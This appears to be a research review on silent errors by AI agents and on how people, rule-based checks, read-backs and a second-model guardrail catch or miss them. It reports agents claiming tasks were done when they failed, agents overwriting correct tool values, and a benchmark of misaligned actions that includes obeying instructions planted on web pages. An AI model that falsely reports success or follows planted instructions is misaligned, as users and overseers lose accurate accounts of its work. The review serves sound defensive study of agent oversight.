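| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when the user accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* expresses the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual results are spread. It includes a small correction for small samples. For the first row, the spread is 61.7 seconds and the correction is about 0.97:

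*g* = (229.6 − 270.8) ÷ 61.7 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, regardless of sign. These labels don't show whether an effect matters in practice. Here the "medium" effect is a saving of 41 seconds.

The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the time taken to recognise a wrong answer, it runs from a large saving to a slight delay, so the new interface may not save any time. For accuracy, it runs from a medium loss to a large gain. The study found no accuracy benefit among its 12 participants, but it doesn't rule one out. The interval for the rise in participants' confidence on missed errors barely excludes zero. Its calculation also treats each judgement as coming from a different person, although several came from the same one, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

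According to counts calculated from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from the right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the ordinary interface.

The green ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but relied on the agent's own log, so the interface displayed a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

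Participants' access to the web may also have hidden a difference between the interfaces, because many used it to do the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Checks that do not test the mistake

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed the checking process more closely. They studied a coding agent rather than one that operates a graphical interface, but their participants similarly received finished work with no error signal.

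Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python completed six short tasks each. The agent wrote its code directly into the participant's file. The participant then had to run automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect.

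Participants failed to resolve 43 of the 71 silent defects with available results (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so their confidence was of little use in detecting mistakes.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage the participant reached | Tasks |
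|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways, bringing the total to 28. Participants most often failed by checking something that wasn't relevant. Many reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its work. In five cases, participants had evidence of the defect but did not understand it.

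One task was to add up a member's charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. But the participant had to suspect a problem with refunds before thinking of that test.

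Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find defects, but finding a defect also gave them more work to do. Some defects were also harder to find than others. The share that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall miss rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

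Professional developers may also trust a passed test too much, since a test checks only the cases it contains. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describes developers who use test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

### Results that look like answers

Users can miss an error even in a visible result if the result has the form they expect. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 questions about several databases to each of 20 people who knew SQL, the standard database query language. Half wrote the queries themselves, and half used an interface in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read and edit before running it. Unlike an agent that makes changes, this system only retrieves data.

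One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people with the AI interface submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, which also matched authors with the surname Adams. The query ran without error and returned 39 instead of 21, both of which are believable numbers.

In the AI group, 34 of the 65 wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. The same was true of 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own queries, so these errors are not unique to AI. But someone who receives a query may never consider what "named Adam" means, which they would have had to decide if they had written the query themselves. Cheerful remarks during the task did not reliably predict a correct answer.

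### Attention follows the agent

Watching the agent as it works creates its own difficulties, though it may seem safer than checking afterwards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using *dark patterns*, website designs that steer people into choices they might not want, such as a box that is already ticked. Unlike an agent's ordinary mistakes, these traps are deliberate, but the consequence can be the same because the website accepts the unwanted choice without reporting an error.

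The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. They supervised it by watching a split-screen recording, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in the other. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip ahead to show disagreement.

Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the web page.

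Participants also concentrated on whatever the agent was using and overlooked the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call *attentional tunnelling*. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and saw that the bags might be too small. The product looked fine by itself, and only comparing it with the alternatives raised a doubt, which shows how a supervisor can miss a wrong object.

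Supervision still helped somewhat. In Tang and colleagues' detailed results, avoidance of the dark pattern rose in ten of the 16 tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two, although they state that participants were less likely to fall for it in 14. Some gains were large, such as the rise from 33% to 80% when boxes were ticked in advance.

The study compared people who supervised Operator with people who did the task themselves, so it doesn't show how much a supervisor adds to the agent. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided the trap or stopped to ask the user in all 16 tasks, so the agent probably deserves part of the credit. The supervisors contributed mainly by being cautious. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This can prevent an error the supervisor hasn't identified,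 but it won't work if the agent's behaviour looks normal.

Replaying a run later lets users review it at their own pace, but it takes more time. In *ReUseIt*, Liu, Sra and colleagues (2026) gave six people recordings of web tasks and told them that the agent had failed. The participants found problems in all the recordings, but they needed about 15 minutes for three recordings and remained unsure of some causes. The agent's runs of such tasks lasted less than three minutes on average.

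Many of the mistakes were small. On Booking.com, an agent tried to add adults but pressed the "+" next to "children". On Google Flights, another chose "round trip" when the user wanted a one-way ticket. A viewer can see each mistake on the screen, but perhaps only for a few seconds. Someone who believes the run succeeded has little reason to spend five minutes looking for them.

The longer an agent works alone, the more chances a user has to miss an error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies reported incidents of failed interaction between people and agents. In 152 of these incidents, nobody caught an existing error in time. In 38 of those 152, the agent carried the error through several steps without revealing it to the user. By the end, a user may see only the last of several results that all depend on the same mistake.

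### Earlier successes

People check an agent's work less after it has performed well. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and one explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several said they deliberately chose to check less on unimportant tasks. This is often sensible, because if an agent is almost always right, checking everything would take more effort than it saves. But users get no warning when the agent does make an error.

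A visible failure may restore some caution, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it to 18%. The researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

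Feedback on silent mistakes may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw whether their solutions had been correct. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice could account for some of this improvement.

### Older research on automation

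Researchers described this kind of problem long before language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises the first irony as the operator's contribution becoming more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced. Bainbridge also held that a person needs skill to supervise a machine even when the machine does the skilled work.

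The programming study fits this argument. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowledge of the work itself did help, but people may lose it if they stop doing the work. One interviewee said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI."

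Users may miss an error because they don't know the software feature involved. Someone who never opens the formatting menu in a word processor may not know that a page number has an alignment setting, and so may not notice that the agent chose the wrong one. This can happen even though office tasks need less specialised skill than running a factory, and anyone can recognise some errors, such as Robin in place of Robert.

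*Complacency* means monitoring a system too little, typically because it has been reliable. *Automation bias* means relying on a system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong information from the system.

The participant who trusted the log over the shopping cart made a commission error, whereas a programmer who stops looking because the automatic checks have passed makes an omission error. Silent errors by definition produce no warning, so they encourage omission errors. If the agent also reports success, the user has wrong information as well as no warning.

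*Automation*, a report on an experiment with automated decision aids, compared how people responded to the same events with and without an aid. The omission errors came from having the aid, not from a general tendency towards complacency, so training or reminders to be careful may not be enough to prevent them. The aid also modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail. By analogy, an agent could make its users more accurate overall but worse at noticing its mistakes. None of the agent studies here directly compares these two effects.

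### When the meaning of "correct" changes

To catch an error, a user needs a standard to judge the result by. Researchers can set that standard in advance, as Althoubi did, but ordinary users often decide what they want during the task.

In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants changed the task after seeing what was possible. Some added dishes once they saw a menu, and others asked for a different file format. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added the fries and garlic puffs to the original task. After such a change, the written request no longer describes what the user wants, so neither the user nor the agent can check the result against it alone.

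Users can also lower their standards. One participant received five of the six matching tuna recipes and noticed the gap, but considered five "probably good enough". The result was still an error under the original request.

The aquarium task didn't have a single answer either, because the price varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. The agent picked a price without asking. Users who hadn't thought about which price to use could not notice that the agent had chosen for them, although some might have objected if they had known.

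### How noticeable users think failures are

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure in Reddit posts about AI agents, mostly from coding communities. They then gave 73 experienced users five short written scenarios each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

The failures rated most serious also tended to be those expected to be hardest to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relationship. Failures that ranked as both serious and hard to notice included reporting actions the agent had never performed and taking consequential steps without asking.

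These ratings are opinions about scenarios and do not measure what people actually detect. The two ratings may also influence each other, since a failure can seem more serious because it is hard to see.

People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. Experience may teach users what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so someone who had a silent error without noticing it would answer "never experienced".

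Users also fail to recall some errors they have experienced. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 participants to recall a failure without any prompt, only 36 described a specific one. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. Interviews and online posts, including those about web agents using wrong dates and recipients, probably undercount silent errors for both reasons.

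### Errors visible before and after execution

Some errors are visible before they do any harm. For example, the user can see a wrong name in the payee field before pressing "Send", or a wrong date in a booking form before paying. Other errors become visible only afterwards, such as a formatting rule that also changes blank cells, or a "Saved" message for a record that the server never stored. A defect in refund handling can stay hidden even longer, until a customer asks for money back.

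The studies test different parts of this sequence:

| Study | What participants examined | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | A browser agent at work and its results | During and after the run |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second and third studies | Finished answers to factual questions | After the run |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that the agent had already written | After the edit, before handing it over |
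| Tang and colleagues | A recording of an agent using websites | During the run, with a chance to object |
| Liu and colleagues | Recordings of runs that participants knew had failed | After the run |
| Ipeirotis and Zheng | A database query and its result | Before and after the query ran |
| Mittal and colleagues | Written scenarios | No test of detection |

The two most precise miss rates, 46% for the agent's wrong answers and 61% for silent defects in code, both come from reviews of finished work. They are weak evidence of how often a user would overlook the wrong name in a payment form. Checking the form should be easier, because the user knows the right name and has only a few fields to read. But users may still miss the error, since participants could read the whole "Adam" query before they ran it and still chose the wrong search.

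None of these experiments measured how often people notice a single wrong value in a form an agent has just filled in. The sessions lasted an hour or two, and participants usually knew that checking was part of the job. In daily use, someone may approve dozens of correct forms before a wrong one appears, and may have stopped reading them by then.

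## Which errors can fixed rules and state checks catch?

Since neither agents nor users reliably notice silent errors, developers can add automatic checks. Some inspect an action before it runs, and others inspect the program's data afterwards. The simplest are fixed rules, which always give the same answer for the same input. A fixed rule can reject a payment to someone who isn't in the contact list. To stop the payment to Robin, the rule's input must also include the name the user gave, "Robert".

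### Commands and code edits

Althoubi tested a fixed-rule checker on 9,930 terminal commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid commands from a collection written by people. Each of the others had one planted fault: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, or an unsupported option. The checker tested the syntax, looked for the program on the computer, and compared each option with a list taken from the program's help text.

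The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, because they test directly for what makes those commands invalid. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, which flagged real options that were missing from its list. When the checker ignored one ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% of valid commands and it missed no additional faults. But none of the planted faults was of that type, so the test could not show whether ignoring it would cause the checker to miss faults.

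Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, which is surely far more than in normal use. If only 100 of 10,000 commands were invalid, the original checker would flag about 96 of them and 990 valid ones, so

precision = 96 ÷ 1,086 = 8.8%

This is tolerable for a warning that the agent can override but not for a block. Althoubi suggests blocking only on the two exact checks.

Most of these faults would have caused an error message even without the checker. The experiment therefore shows that a lightweight check can reject malformed commands, but not how many silent errors it would prevent.

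The second experiment measured silent errors directly. Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files, specified the intended result of each in advance, and wrote each edit in several formats. To imitate a file that changes after the agent has read it, the test changed the file's indentation or inserted or deleted lines above the target before applying an edit.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Silently wrong |
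|---|---|---|
| Exact text to replace | 17.6% | 0% |
| The same text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Surrounding lines (a "unified diff") | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When lines shifted by one, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files. There is still a line 40 after the shift, for example, so the software accepts an edit to it. An edit that quotes the text it replaces fails with an error if that text isn't there, but exact quotation also often fails when a person could easily have found the right place.

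Names are safer than numbers only if they are unique. Edits that named a whole function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in unchanged files, because some files had two functions with the same name. Quoted text can also appear more than once in a file, and exact quotation produced silent errors in 2.0% of trials when the software took the first match instead of refusing ambiguous ones.

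Althoubi also built a stricter tool, Robust-Apply. It accepts an approximate match only if its similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the next best match by 0.20. The tool made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

### Clicking by position or by label

The way an agent expresses an action determines whether a check can catch a mistake in it. If the agent quotes the text it expects to find on a line, the software can compare the quote with the file. It can't do this if the agent gives only a line number.

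The same reasoning should apply to screens, although neither experiment tested them. A click at given coordinates resembles a line-number edit, because some element almost always occupies that position. An instruction to press "the button labelled Send" resembles quoted text, because it gives the element's label and role (the kind of control it is), and the software can refuse if no such element exists. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that agents tied to page elements coped with layout changes, while those using coordinates failed.

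An agent that needs to click by coordinates could also supply the label and role of the element it expects to click. Just before the click, the software would look up the element at that position and compare its label and role with those the agent supplied. On the Forbes page, the software would find an advertisement instead of the expected link, and in the WhatsApp case, the agent's own status panel.

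This check couldn't always identify a single control, because a page may have two "Cancel" buttons and some icons have no label. The software would then have to refuse the click or ask for more detail, such as the menu that contains the control. The check also wouldn't detect that the agent named the wrong control. If the user wants to add an adult and the agent deliberately names the "+" next to "children", the check would allow the click.

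*StructAgent* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, uses different evidence to check different kinds of actions. For mouse and keyboard actions, it relies mainly on text descriptions of the interface and a model that inspects screenshots. When the agent edits a file or runs a command, the system can check the state of the file or application instead.

### Turning the request into conditions

None of these checks uses the request itself. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, describe VeriSafe Agent, which does. It translates the request into logical conditions and tests them before a phone agent's action takes effect. For the bank transfer, the conditions might be

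payee = "Robert" ∧ amount = 40 → Send

where ∧ means "and". The formula allows the agent to press "Send" only if both conditions hold. The system works as follows:

1. The app's developer declares which facts matter, such as the payee and the amount, and which buttons change them. This takes about 5 to 10 lines of code for each group of related facts.
2. When the user makes a request, a language model writes the conditions in terms of those facts.
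3. When the agent presses a button, the app works out what the press would change before running the button's normal code.
4. An ordinary program compares the expected change with the conditions. It either lets the action through or tells the agent which condition is unmet.

The conditions can also cover cases where the agent should do nothing. A user might want a table at a certain restaurant before 7 PM, and no reservation if none is free. One rule permits a reservation if the restaurant, date and time are right and a table is available. Another counts the task as complete if no table is available. Without the second rule, an agent that correctly did nothing would appear to have failed.

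Researchers tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 requests in 18 apps. Half matched a recorded sequence of actions, and half had a detail changed, such as "newly released books" instead of "top-selling books", so that the recorded actions were wrong. VeriSafe Agent judged 94.3% correctly when it translated each request into conditions from scratch. Accuracy rose to 98.3% when it could reuse suitable conditions from earlier translations. It then wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct sequences and missed 0.7% of the wrong ones.

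These rates correspond to about four false alarms and one miss. If only 50 of 1,000 tasks went wrong in practice, the same rates would produce about 26 false alarms and about 50 correct alarms. Real mistakes may also be harder to catch than altered requests. On 50 harder requests with more steps and conditions, accuracy was 88% from scratch and 94% with reuse. A majority vote over repeated translations raised these figures to 96% and 100%.

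The feedback also helped the agent complete tasks. It completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks without help, 19 with conditions written from scratch and 23 when conditions could be reused. The agent can learn exactly what to change from a message such as "the date must be today."

Because most of the test apps were commercial products, Lee and colleagues couldn't add the required code to them. They labelled the apps' screens by hand instead, which they consider equivalent. This test couldn't reveal the gaps that developers would leave by forgetting to declare facts.

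VeriSafe Agent strictly enforces the conditions only for actions that the agent marks as critical. For other actions, it gives a warning but allows the action if the agent repeats it. This makes sense when someone buys three apples by pressing "+" three times, since the first press leaves the quantity temporarily wrong. But an agent that mistakes "Send" for another button may not mark the action as critical. Developers could probably avoid this by marking such buttons as critical in the app.

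The conditions also cover only what they mention. If the agent booked the right table but also signed the user up for a newsletter, the sign-up could go undetected because no condition refers to it.

Later systems apply logic to function calls rather than screens. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) records each call and tests whether the next proposed call would break a rule about order, such as a requirement to authenticate the user first. *MENTOR* (2026) turns a manual and the definitions of the available functions into checks on the order of calls and on their arguments. Rules from a manual are the same for every customer, so a payment to the wrong person could satisfy all of them.

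### When the translation is wrong

Once the conditions exist, VeriSafe Agent compares them with the app's state mechanically. The language model can still make a mistake when it writes them, and the consequences depend on the mistake:

- *A missing condition*: if the model leaves out "before 7 PM", the check allows a reservation at 9 PM, and the error remains silent.
- *An excessive condition*: the check blocks a correct action. Lee and colleagues warn that one incorrect condition could stop a whole task, although this didn't happen in their tests.
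- *A wrong condition*: if the model writes "Robin", the check blocks a correct payment to Robert and tells the agent to change the payee to Robin.

A wrong condition can therefore turn an agent's correct action into an error, which makes it worse than having no check.

VeriSafe Agent tries to catch errors in two ways when a model translates a request into conditions. A program first checks the syntax and types, and would reject a condition such as "name ≥ 100". A second model then turns the conditions back into plain language, and a third compares the result with the request. This comparison should often reveal a missing time limit, but it is less likely to help if the request is ambiguous and all three models read it the same way.

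The first of these safeguards isn't enough on its own. Most of the wrong specifications in the what-if study by Gathani and colleagues still compiled, and a wrong condition for a phone app can also be well formed.

Conditions can also become outdated. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reusable acceptance rules for web agents on 97 tasks. In one case, the required identity changed but the rule still checked for the old one, and the agent's result got worse after the rule rejected it. With the general feedback used in these tests, agents delivered the most correct results when they continued without the rule's verdict. A system that reuses conditions from past requests has to update any names or dates in them.

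Approximate matching may let a wrong name pass as the right one. VeriSafe Agent compares texts by meaning so that it can match "Jan 01" with "January 1st". It converts each text into a list of numbers, measures how similar the lists are, and treats a score of 0.7 or more as a match. Lee and colleagues don't report how this method handles similar names. Robert and Robin are both short first names, so they might score above 0.7. For payees, comparing account numbers exactly would be much safer.

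### The Robin transfer

The table applies these checks to the mistaken payment of 40 euros to Robin. No study has tested this example, so the outcomes are inferred from how the checks work.

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The call has the right format | Passes |
| The payee exists and the balance is sufficient | Passes |
| The click lands on the button the agent named | Passes |
| The user logged in before the payment | Passes |
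| The payee matches the name in the request | Fails, if the translation is right and the match is exact |
| The same check, after the speech recogniser wrote "Robin" | Passes |

The first four checks compare the payment with the app or its rules, and a payment to Robin passes all four. The fifth compares the payment with the request, so it can't catch the error if the request already contains the wrong name. It also can't determine which of two contacts named Robert the user meant, but it could block the payment until the user chooses one.

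### Success codes without the action

Checks before execution can't show that an allowed action will work. The software may report success without doing anything, so the agent needs evidence of what happened.

When a terminal program ends, it returns a number called an exit status, and 0 conventionally means success. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 158 commands that ask a question before acting, such as whether to delete some files. The software that runs an agent often closes the program's input because nobody is there to answer. The program then uses a default answer or stops.

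Of the 156 commands that gave a clear result when run with closed input, 81 failed with an error, but 18 (11.5%) returned the success code 0 without performing the action. For example, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data, removed nothing. Another 12 acted without the usual confirmation, including `ssh-keygen`, which created a security key without a passphrase.

The 11.5% applies only to commands that prompt for an answer. Closed input is common, however, because seven of the eight agent programs in the study closed the input when no terminal was attached.

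The tool, also called Receipt, keeps the input open, checks with the operating system whether the program is waiting for an answer, and passes the result to the agent. Across five models, false claims of success fell from 34 to 9. The tool detected 85.0% of the tested waits, with no false alarms.

A screen-based agent has a similar problem when it gets an "OK" for a click that the program ignored. In *Coati* (2026), a system for phone agents, a small model compares the screens before and after some actions with the expected result. If the evidence is insufficient, the agent looks at the screen again instead of assuming success. It stops after several consecutive failures on the same target.

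### Reading the result back

An agent can also perform a *read-back*, inspecting the data after a change to check that the change was made as intended. Some of the clearest evidence on read-backs comes from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models with small calendar, task and mail services that agents used through function calls rather than a screen.

Each agent first completed a task successfully. The researchers then changed a detail of the service without announcing it. For instance, they renamed the field for an event's participants from `attendees` to `guests`. The service still accepted calls with `attendees` but ignored that field, so it stored the event without participants. Agents often repeated the old call even when the definition they were given listed the new field. With complete documentation, agents reported that the task was done in 347 of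 348 failed runs.

In 281 runs, the agent began with an out-of-date call but could have found the correct form. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether it then read the result back:

| After the out-of-date call | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the result back | 94 | 3 |
| It did not | 1 | 183 |

On its own, the table shows only an association, because the agents chose whether to check, and that choice varied by model. Qwen3.8-Flash read back after every first write, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Inkling never did. A model that checks its work may also be better at correcting it. The 183 failures are less surprising, since an agent is unlikely to fix a wrong call it has no reason to revisit.

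Other comparisons in the study provide causal evidence. Xu and colleagues added an instruction to read back the stored data and correct any mismatch. On the same kinds of tasks, success rose from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% when the documentation omitted what some values meant. With complete documentation, all five models with room to improve did better. MiniMax-M3, for example, rose from 5% to 81%.

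The instruction also told agents to consult the documentation if something didn't match, so this effect reflects the whole procedure of checking and correcting. A second comparison isolates the check better. Agents received a written record of an earlier task, with or without a read-back step. They tended to copy the step, and the success rate was 88% with it and 58% without it.

Read-back therefore caused more runs to succeed in this setting, but the effect was smaller than the table shows. It also took time, as the instruction raised the average number of model calls per task from 4.0 to 6.5 with complete documentation.

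Software can make it easier for an agent to check its work by returning the stored data after every change. This raised the success rate from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received data that showed the mistake and made no further change. A fixed rule that compared the stored data with the intended result would have been more dependable, provided its conditions were correct.

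Developers can also prevent some of these mistakes by rejecting unknown fields. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite SilentProbe, a study of functions that real online services offer to other software. In that study, violations were silent for 44 of the 61 requirements that services stated only in prose, and for none of the 111 that a program could check.

### Independent witnesses and protected fields

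Reading back the requested change doesn't reveal overreach, since the agent may also have altered something else. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, address this with TaskVM, a system that works through the screen and keeps three descriptions of each task:

- *Desired state*: what the agent should change.
- *Preserved state*: what must stay the same.
- *Observed state*: what the applications now display.

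Suppose a user wants to postpone a briefing by one day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must not. The task counts as complete only if the observed state includes both required changes and the original flight booking.

A separate verifier must confirm the agent's report before the task is closed. Without access to the agent's reasoning, it takes new screenshots, looks for visible evidence of the requested change (a *witness*), and checks that the protected fields still have their old values. The witness must show that the agent made the change, so something that was already true doesn't count.

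TaskVM met every applicable requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. The three-task lead over the direct agent could easily be due to chance. TaskVM also took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, although it made fewer model calls.

The rule for completing a task is fixed, but a model has to read the screenshots. GPT-5.6-sol filled every role in the test, so if it misreads a small label when acting, it may well misread it again when verifying, even without seeing the earlier reasoning.

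The protection also covers only facts that someone has listed and that the screen displays. In Yin and colleagues' email example, the verifier could detect that the agent had marked an unrelated message as read, but only if that message was among the protected ones.

Some changes never appear on the screen. *OS-Sentinel* (2025), a safety system for phone agents, computes a digital fingerprint of the file system's records at each step. If a hidden settings file changes, so does the fingerprint. This method needs no list of protected files, but the fingerprint shows only that something has changed. The system checks for general dangers such as unauthorised settings, and it can't determine whether a change matches what the user asked for.

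### Wrong values from other software

An agent may also receive a wrong value from one of its tools and pass it on. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine online-shopping workflows that used function calls. In one example, a tool lists a user's main interest as blockchain, when the user mostly watches local football videos. Both interests are valid entries, so the tool reports no error.

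In one study, ten models received the same partly completed tasks with a correct value, a silently wrong value or a visible failure at the same point. After a wrong value or a visible failure, the agent could recover by calling the original tool again.

| Condition | Tasks completed, range across models |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% |
| Visible failure | 51–56% |
| Silently wrong value | 28–40% |

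The models noticed the silent errors in only 21–34% of runs. Categories that were too broad or too narrow did the most damage, reducing success to 18% of its normal level. When the wrong value was a similar but different item, which is closest to the Robin error, success was still 61% of normal.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a *State Checker* with three of the models. Despite its name, it is a prompt rather than a fixed rule. It tells the model to treat every tool result as possibly wrong and consider whether to verify it before use. The models noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors but completed no more tasks.

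Some agents found the correct value but later replaced it with their own assumption, and others found it but added claims that it didn't support. A fixed rule that compares the value the agent found with its final answer might catch the first kind of mistake, though the researchers didn't test one.

### Changes that a later check cannot undo

A check after a change is useful only if someone can still repair the damage. Yang and colleagues divide actions into three groups for TaskVM. Clearing a draft is *reversible*, because the agent can restore the earlier state. Sending a mistaken notification is *compensatable*, because a second message can correct it, although people may already have read the first. Completing a payment is *irreversible*, because the agent cannot take the money back.

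TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials of reversible changes. For irreversible actions, it notifies the user that undo isn't available.

The read-back results have the same limitation, because a read-back finds an error only after the agent has acted. Even when told to check, the agents made a first call that was out of date in 84% of runs and corrected it afterwards. That works for a calendar entry, but if the first call sends an email to the wrong person, a read-back can only show that the email was sent.

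Many programs have an intermediate stage at which a check can still prevent an error. In van Dam's banking app, the assistant fills in the transfer form before the bank receives the order. The software can read back the completed form and compare the payee with the request before anyone presses "Send". If a single function call fills in the details and sends the money, the check has to come before the call.

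## Can a second model tell that an action departs from the user's intent?

A fixed rule can stop the payment to Robin only if someone has already written a condition about the payee. A second language model can work without one, by reading the request and the screen and judging whether the proposed action fits. In one test, such a guardrail caught 77% of the bad actions, and 90% of its alarms were correct. But 44% of the actions in that test were bad. Bad actions are surely much rarer in everyday use, so most of the guardrail's alarms there would probably be false.

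### What counts as an aligned action

The guardrail comes from Ning, Jones and colleagues, whose three categories of off-task action appeared earlier. They call an action *aligned* if it meets three conditions:

1. It serves the user's instruction, not some other instruction such as text planted on a web page.
2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. It can reasonably be seen as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

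An action that breaks any of these is *misaligned*. An aligned action may still be slow, exploratory or unsuccessful, as long as it genuinely attempts to advance the user's goal. The guardrail has to classify an action before it runs, so it must predict the consequences.

Pressing "Send" on a transfer to Robin breaks the second condition. Typing "Robin" into the payee field is harder to classify, because no money has moved yet and typing a name there is a normal part of the task. Right-aligning the page number might even count as an aligned action, since the agent was trying to do what the user asked. So many, but not all, silent errors are misaligned actions.

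### A benchmark of single actions

Ning and colleagues built MisActBench to test guardrails. It contains 558 agent runs with 2,264 labelled actions, 1,000 of which are misaligned. Of the misaligned actions, 562 follow planted instructions, 210 do harm without an attacker, and 228 are irrelevant to the task.

One annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space. Three others then labelled each remaining action, and the majority decided. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

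κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators probably agreed more because the guidelines told them to choose "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly support the task, and because they also saw the screen after the action, which a guardrail cannot do.

### How DeAction checks an action

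The guardrail, DeAction, sees the request, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a short written summary of each earlier step. It doesn't need the agent's reasoning. It works in up to three stages:

1. *Fast check*: a model decides whether the action is an obvious step toward the user's goal. If so, the action runs.
2. *Systematic analysis*: otherwise, a model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke does, predicts the result and compares that with the request.
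3. *Correction*: if the action seems misaligned, the agent receives the explanation and proposes another. In the live tests, this could happen up to three times.

The researchers compared DeAction with two earlier methods, which they adapted to work with screenshots. Task Shield breaks the request and the action into small instructions and compares them in pairs. InferAct infers the agent's task from its behaviour, then compares that task with the actual request.

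The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Model | Precision | Recall | Aligned actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |
| Task Shield | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| InferAct | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |
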